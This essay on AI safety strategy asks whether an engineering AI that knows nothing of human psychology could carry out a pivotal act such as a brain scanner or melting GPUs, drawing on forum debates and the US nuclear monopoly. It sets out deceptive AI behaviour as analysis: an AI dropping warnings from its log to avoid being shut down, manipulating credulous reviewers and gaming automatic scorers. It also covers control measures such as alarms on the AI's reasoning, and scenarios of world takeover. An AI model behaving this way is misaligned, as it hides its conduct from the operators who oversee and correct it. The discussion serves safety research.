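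### Reasoning about agents in general

An audience member thought an AI could attack its operators without knowing they were human. This is a different problem, because such an AI wouldn't have to study people first.

If the blade designer's runs keep ending shortly after a certain warning appears in its log, it can infer that something reads the log and acts on it. Leaving out the warning then looks useful, whether the reader is a person, a committee or a program. Poker shows that fairly abstract reasoning about opponents can lead to deception when the rules are known. The log example shows how an AI might discover some of the rules for itself.

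The AI can't use this kind of reasoning, though, to learn that the engineer eats lunch with a technician who saw the warning on another screen. An AI that knows only that it faces some agent will probably make mistakes of this sort, and each mistake gives the operators another chance to catch it. I expect it to do better against an automatic monitor, which doesn't talk to coworkers.

Shah thought that anyone who wants to exclude the reasoning behind a treacherous turn should also exclude reasoning about agents. But the same audience member pointed out that AI safety research relies on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, so an AI that couldn't think about agents couldn't help with that research.

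Excluding it may also be impossible, as Garrabrant feared. A powerful AI has to decide how to divide its computing time among problems, which is a little like being an agent. He thought an AI might do this without representing itself as an agent, and that this might be enough for useful work.

### How much protection ignorance gives

Ignorance of psychology would probably reduce the harms that depend on knowing what a particular person believes. These include picking out the most credulous reviewer by understanding him, inventing a colleague to reassure him, and keeping track for months of which story it told to whom. If an engineer became suspicious and asked for a 1,000-hour test, an AI that didn't understand her would have trouble talking her out of it.

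Keeping an AI ignorant of psychology would do almost nothing about a blade that passes a 100-hour test but cracks at 150 hours. Nor would it do much about software break-ins, cheating an automatic scorer, or habits that training selects because reviewers fail to notice them. Operators have to deal with these through longer tests, better instruments, secure computers, and rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval.

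Ignorance of psychology is most believable as a protection when the AI is moderately better than human engineers, has a limited job, and learns little about its operators beyond their decisions. The protection weakens as the AI becomes able to work out how its operators think from those decisions, and it would be reckless to count on it for an AI far beyond human ability. No experiment has found the point where it fails. The systems that manipulated people had learned from human text, and the clearest cases of deception without psychology come from games and simulations. An AI that could melt the world's GPUs would have to be very good at engineering, and nobody knows whether the protection would still hold at that level.

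## Whether a world-altering act can succeed without predicting people's reactions

Suppose the engineering AI works as its proponents hope. It has little information about people, misleads nobody, and gives its operators a sound design for a machine that could change the world. The operators still have to build the machine and use it among billions of people who never agreed to the plan, and the AI can't predict how any of them will respond.

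Brain scanning is a good test case. In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant mentioned it as something a STEM AI might make possible. With a detailed enough scan, a computer could emulate a brain by running it as software, as in Arbital's example of the fifty researchers. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* likes this as an alternative to melting the world's GPUs, and would run thousands of very fast copies of the best available thinkers.

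### The stages of a brain-scanning project

The scanner project has six stages, and each requires some knowledge of people.

| Stage | What someone must know about people | Whether operators could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the act | Whether emulated researchers would make the world safer, and who would object to them | Partly, as a judgment about politics and values |
| Designing the technology | How brain tissue is built and how fast it decays; whether an emulation still thinks like the person | The AI can learn about tissue; operators can question the emulation |
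| Building the machine | What suppliers and inspectors will ask, and which employees might leak the plan | Mostly, though secret projects often leak |
| Deploying it | Who will volunteer, what the law requires, how a volunteer will feel on waking up as software | Partly; doctors know about consent, but nobody has met an emulated person |
| Handling reactions | What governments, rival laboratories and the public will do when they find out | Poorly, because there is no precedent |
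| Keeping the result in place | Whether the emulated researchers stick to their task, and whether others build dangerous AI anyway | Very poorly, because the forecast covers years |

One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argued that resources and time limit pivotal acts more than intelligence does. An AI may design new factories and supply chains quickly, but its supporters have to build them before it has much influence on the world.

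A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimeters. If one microscope could record a cubic millimeter per day, 1,000 microscopes would need more than three years to record a single brain. Finishing in a month would take 40,000 microscopes, and an order that large would make someone at the company supplying them wonder what they were for.

### Facts about brains and facts about minds

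Much of what the AI needs to know is about bodies, such as how thick a skull is, how quickly a brain deteriorates once its blood supply stops, and how much chemical preservation shrinks tissue. None of this requires knowing what a person believes about her neighbors.

The boundary is less clear when the AI has to decide how much detail to record. An emulation might need only the connections between neurons, or it might also need the chemistry at each connection. Somebody has to build emulations to find out which ones work. A reader of Critch's essay suggested starting with small pieces of living tissue that contain little or no brain. A limited AI would build a system that learned how to emulate tissue in general, and people would then use that system, without the AI, on increasingly complex animals and finally on humans. The reader thought this would be inefficient but not obviously hopeless,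 though it would probably come too late. Some others in the discussion expected neuroscience to be a bigger obstacle than building fast enough computers. Others pointed out that computers able to run emulated people could also run AI beyond human level.

Operators can test an emulated mouse by putting it in an emulated maze. To test an emulated person, they would have to find out whether she remembers her sister and still keeps her promises. They could do this by talking to her, but they would have to be careful about what they told the AI afterward. If they reported that she no longer recognized her sister, and the AI used that report to correct the scanner, the AI would have learned something about how people recognize each other.

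The finished scan presents a larger problem, because it would be the most detailed human model yet made. An AI with access to a working emulation could test many explanations on it to find one the emulation believed. The operators would therefore have to keep the AI's computers apart from the scans, and perhaps retire the AI once the scanner worked. Failed trial emulations might also suffer, which is the harm that Yudkowsky wanted a behaviorist genie to avoid. Designing a brain scanner is a possible job for an AI that knows nothing about minds, but it carries more risk than designing a better transistor.

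### Shah's objection

In his comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay, Shah asked when research on AI without human models would make a difference. He guessed that the essay wasn't about a world with very strong global coordination. That left the case where one group makes a sudden leap to AGI and quickly uses it for a pivotal act.

If that group wanted to avoid human models only after the act, it could take its time, and research done today would matter little, except perhaps for persuading people in advance. Shah concluded that the research matters mainly if the AI lacks human models before and during the act. The AI and its operators then have to gain control of the world's situation, but the AI can't consider how society will respond to its actions. This seems to leave only plans that humans devise, built around a narrow "superpower" such as a powerful new technology.

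Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but said he had only intuition to go on. He added that the safety measures would also have to be loose enough for the AI to remain useful in the act. He thought the proponents should say so if their real reason was that every other path looked even more doomed, and two years later Garrabrant largely did.

Suppose the AI has two designs for the brain scanner. The first takes three years to scan a brain, and the second takes a week but requires a rare isotope that countries otherwise buy for weapons programs. The AI would presumably recommend the second, since it would treat the isotope as just an ingredient. It would miss that ordering the isotope would alarm an intelligence agency, which might then shut the project down.

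In 2021 Shah said that somebody might be able to take over the world using great scientific knowledge alone. He would bet against it except in some fairly strange scenarios, though perhaps not with 99% confidence.

### Leaving people to the operators

Proponents can answer that the design divides the work this way on purpose. The AI would do what people haven't been able to do, such as scan a whole human brain. The operators would deal with governments and suppliers, as people have for centuries without superhuman help. Yudkowsky treats the politics of a pivotal act as a separate problem from alignment. He said it looks "a lot less impossible", although he doesn't know how to solve it either.

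Garrabrant argued that nothing about intelligence rules out a world-altering act that relies only on science. He imagined a universe whose physics gave unlimited computing power to anyone who could reverse one particular hash, a code that is easy to produce but very hard to undo. An AI that knew only computer science could obtain that power, and people could use it to run a safer procedure that needs an enormous amount of computation. Our universe doesn't work this way, but whether it contains a similar shortcut depends on physics and technology. He admitted that he couldn't give a good example using real physics.

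The operators could make the isotope problem easier by asking the AI to list physical side effects, including every material it needs, how much electricity the scanner draws, and whether the volunteer survives. A person who reads that the volunteer would die can predict trouble without the AI having to understand why.

Much of what the operators need to forecast has no precedent, though. Nobody knows how a court would treat an emulation's claim to the house of the woman who died when she was scanned, or how voters would react to a thousand copies of her. If success depended on correctly predicting how eight groups would respond, and the operators had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, they would get all eight right only 17% of the time. The real odds might be better, because the operators could recover from some mistakes, or worse, because one government's reaction would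 affect the next.

A normal project would test these reactions with surveys and advisers, but a secret project would reveal itself by asking. The operators could instead consult a separate, weaker AI that can predict people well but can't design a scanner. Today's general models could do part of this job. This arrangement would keep the powerful AI from modeling people, but an adviser that predicted people much better than other people can would bring back the danger the design was meant to avoid.

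### Nuclear weapons in 1800

In the Q&A after the 2021 conversation, Ben Pace, who was reading out the questions, disagreed with Shah. He thought someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could probably have used them, or another advanced technology, to gain a large strategic advantage. Shah said he would like to hear a story of how that could happen, but that such a story seemed hard to tell unless the inventor already belonged to a great power.

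Donald Hobson, another participant, imagined an even better weapon, a magic map that destroys any city its owner presses. He couldn't see how to take over the world with it without enormous collateral damage, then reconsidered and said he couldn't really see how to do it even with the damage. The map's owner can destroy cities, but she still needs people to collect taxes and obey her orders in the remaining ones.

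Pace agreed that the obvious way of using the bomb would be unethical. He preferred a plan in which the inventor provided so much value that she was more or less in charge of how the world went. A third participant, Joe Collman, asked how this would address AI. Even if someone took control by conventional means, the world would still have to be made safe, which he thought was the tricky part. Garrabrant answered that technology could make a safer method practical, and offered his Jupiter plan as a proof of concept.

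The scanner does better than the magic map on Collman's question, because it produces researchers who can work on the remaining danger. But it does no better on Shah's question, because if a small company announced that it had such a machine, the nearest government would probably take it.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once had a technical lead like the one a pivotal act requires. Its physicists tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, its aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and no other country had a bomb for the next four years. It was also the strongest country in the world, so it met Shah's condition.

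In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control the world's uranium and every dangerous atomic plant. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. At the end of December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

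The Americans also had less time than they thought. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Soviet scientists tested one on August 29, 1949. A CIA memorandum of September 20, three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science for the American government, had forecast this much better. They wrote in 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take as long as 20 years. The government therefore had a good forecast but no reliable way to tell which one it was. The operators of a pivotal AI could easily be in the same position.

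One reason for the surprise was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory whose loyalties nobody could have discovered by studying the physics of the bomb. He had passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American plutonium design.

The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect test of Shah's objection. The United States didn't try to stop the Soviet program by force, while a pivotal act is supposed to stop dangerous projects whether or not their owners agree. Better forecasting might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had strong reasons to want a bomb whatever the Americans offered. But the case is evidence against assuming that the operators can handle the politics once the engineering works. Most American officials misjudged how long their lead would last, even though it was large and they knew their technology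 well.

### Why melting the GPUs is only an illustration

Yudkowsky has called melting all the world's GPUs an unrealistic pivotal act. He says he uses it as an example because any pivotal act lies outside what people consider acceptable policy, and when someone is indignant about this one, he can reassure them by explaining why nobody would do it.

His reason is technical, because tiny machines would have to travel through the open air over the whole Earth, find the GPUs and destroy them without hurting anyone or damaging vital infrastructure. He thinks aligning an AI well enough to release such machines is much harder than aligning it for the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He has chosen not to name that act, so nobody else can check how much it depends on people's reactions, which makes Shah's objection difficult to test. A reader of Critch's essay allowed that MIRI might have a workable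 plan it couldn't share, but also thought MIRI might be fooling itself.

Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether a government would back the team that melted the GPUs. Without that backing, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, seize the AI and use it for something else. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't see how a team could realistically get into this position, even if someone had solved alignment. The most he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter doubted that Singapore would be strong enough, since larger countries would want the AI for themselves and would be furious about the destroyed property.

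Yudkowsky's partial answer to the threat of force was that machines that can find and melt GPUs can probably melt other things too, or at least show that they could. This might deter an attack on Singapore, but it would also turn the act into a military standoff. The operators would then have to predict how nuclear powers would respond to a threat from a weapon those powers had never seen, and the operators would have very little time to learn.

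The result would also be hard to maintain. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and a group could spread the computing over many small machines. Chip designers could study how the GPU-melting machines recognize their targets and design an AI chip that the machines would overlook. *We should think about the pivotal act again* objects that the idea focuses on hardware and neglects people and power structures, because people whose GPUs are gone can build new ones. One commenter replied that a team with this much power could take further action. That seems right, but an AI ignorant of people couldn't anticipate the designers' next workaround, so it would have to wait until the operators noticed the new chip and described it.

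### Whether minds can stay out of the design

The engineer Eric Drexler recommends a less dramatic use of limited AI in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a forum's collection of his remarks. He thinks such systems could be excellent at bounded jobs in engineering design, strategic planning and tests in which one team attacks and another defends. People could use them to build the physical basis for a world that is hard to attack. The defenders would move first, gather as many resources as they liked, and restrict what future attackers could get. Any plan a powerful hostile AI then made would have limited effect.

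Drexler wrote this in reply to Yudkowsky, in the comments on a 2022 post about using superintelligent systems without letting them conspire. His plan doesn't keep AI ignorant of minds, because an AI that plays the attacker has to think about what the defenders will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant would count that among the dangerous things for an AI to know.

Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thought only about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines built from individual molecules, and about one use for it. The AI would start with no knowledge of AI design, its programmers or other minds. If it began to reason about them anyway, an alarm would go off and the operators would abandon that whole course of research. He wrote that they shouldn't just stop the one line of thought and continue, because the alarm would eventually miss one. If the alarm catches 95% of such thoughts, for example,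 the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is 64%. He still expected the project to fail, but he thought it was much safer than having several AIs spy on each other, since those would all be thinking about minds and deception.

A commenter asked Yudkowsky how he knew that this kind of nanotechnology was possible, and how he knew that anyone could design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about minds. The commenter found it plausible that nobody could. Yudkowsky answered only the first question. He said existing biology, physics and earlier design work give high confidence that people can make molecular machines held together by covalent bonds, which are much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein in shape. He compared their advantage over bacteria to that of airplanes over birds, and added that he was fairly sure Drexler agreed.

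Other commenters doubted that the physics was enough. One thought Yudkowsky was leaving out many intermediate steps and a lot of labor, probably by robots. In this commenter's view, scientific papers from different laboratories, with different equipment and technicians, wouldn't give even a superintelligence enough information to skip the research. An AI without human models would also have to judge which of those papers to believe. A careful reader might distrust a measurement because the laboratory had promised its funders a success. The AI couldn't reason this way, so it would need to repeat the measurement.

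Another commenter suspected that machines that look for computer chips are much harder to make than machines that simply spread. A chip is a physical object with recognizable materials, so an AI could learn to find one without knowing anything about minds. It would have more trouble destroying only the chips that people use for dangerous AI, because which chips those are depends on their owners' purposes.

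Whether a pivotal act can succeed without predicting people's reactions seems to depend on the technology. An AI could plausibly design a molecular assembler from chemistry and experiments alone. A brain scanner requires neuroscience and some way of checking the emulated people, and anything that has to work inside a society requires even more knowledge of people. Yudkowsky's method works best if the technology is used entirely inside a sealed laboratory, but a pivotal act eventually has to affect people outside it.

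### Reactions to the intention

Critch (2022) argued that people would react long before anyone carried out a pivotal act. A company planning one would have to hire staff willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. These staff would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would then be less willing to help the company. He also expected trouble inside the team. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a laboratory intending to burn everyone's GPUs would cause a lot of fear.

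He thought a company on the way to AGI could help influential outsiders pass useful regulations by showing them its surprising capabilities. He also suggested that humanity develop ways to disable computer hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use in an emergency. For example, a dangerous AI might have leaked onto the internet, or a country might be building one carelessly.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that governments had not even banned research that makes germs more dangerous, although everyone understands plagues and far less money is at stake than in AI. He agreed that planning to act alone would cause problems, but thought it would still raise the chance of success by several orders of magnitude compared with waiting for the major governments to act together. Critch accused him of judging the act while ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand.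 Wentworth answered that he had included those effects, and that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one approach without comparing it with the other. Neither gave numbers that would settle the disagreement.

Another commenter took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea, but he thought that a well-meaning team should use an AI that could stop every competing project if it happened to have one. Such a team might cause less fear because it wouldn't have spent years announcing its plan. But it would also have no plan ready and would need a good one quickly.

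Critch's argument applies equally to an AI that understands people and one that doesn't, because the reactions it describes start before either exists, so the operators have to predict them without the finished AI's help. An AI without human models might look less threatening, since it couldn't run a propaganda campaign. But outsiders would have to trust the laboratory's claim that the AI lacked human models, and they would have trouble verifying it for the same reasons the builders would.

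*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a more forceful reaction. It argues that if one country aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the situation the AI superpowers are in.

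Rivals might not do this, because they would have to discover the project in time, and bombing a nuclear power's data center could start a war. But the 40,000 microscopes would be easy to find. Unless the builders could prove that the scanner was only for alignment research, a rival government might reasonably suspect that the owner would use a thousand fast-thinking engineers to design weapons.

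### Acts that depend least on reactions

An act depends less on people's reactions if it finishes before anyone can respond. Running emulated researchers has this advantage. At the speed in Arbital's example, they could do a century of work in under four days. Hobson imagined fitting the century into five minutes, which would require running them at more than ten million times human speed. But the computers and scans would have to exist first, and the years spent making them would give everyone plenty of time to react.

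It also helps if the act takes nothing away from anyone. In the discussion of Critch's essay, one commenter compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. He thought it would obviously be right to release it if it worked, because official approval could take decades while people died. Few people would object to losing influenza. But governments would notice that an unknown group had infected the whole world with something it designed. They would probably want to find that group, and they might fear its power even though the virus was beneficial.

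Pace's plan of becoming influential by providing value has better precedents. Companies and governments have long experience with how people respond to medicines and cheaper electricity, so operators could predict those reactions fairly well. But the plan would be slow and wouldn't by itself prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Drexler's defenses address the danger more directly, and people rarely object to better security for their own property. But many owners would have to install the defenses, and the defenders would have to keep ahead of new attacks.

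Plans based on persuasion or threats depend most on how people react. Critch mentioned media campaigns that would lead the authorities to shut down competitors, and demonstrations of power that would force competitors to stop. An AI that doesn't model people would be nearly useless for designing either. Destroying hardware is an intermediate case, because the destruction itself requires little understanding of psychology but dealing with the aftermath requires a great deal.

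The scanner also lets the project draw on knowledge of people without putting it into the AI. The emulated researchers would understand politics as well as their originals did and have much more time to think about it. They could spend a subjective year considering how one government might respond. But they would still be humans forecasting something unprecedented, and they would need someone outside to carry out their recommendations.

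The people inside such a system would also have reactions of their own. Collman worried that someone who cared about the world might stop answering the assigned questions and do whatever seemed best. Garrabrant said he wouldn't build the system out of someone like that. To avoid choosing such a person, the operators would have to predict who would still stick to the task after a hundred subjective years as software. The AI couldn't help them choose, so they would probably have to rely on interviews and references.
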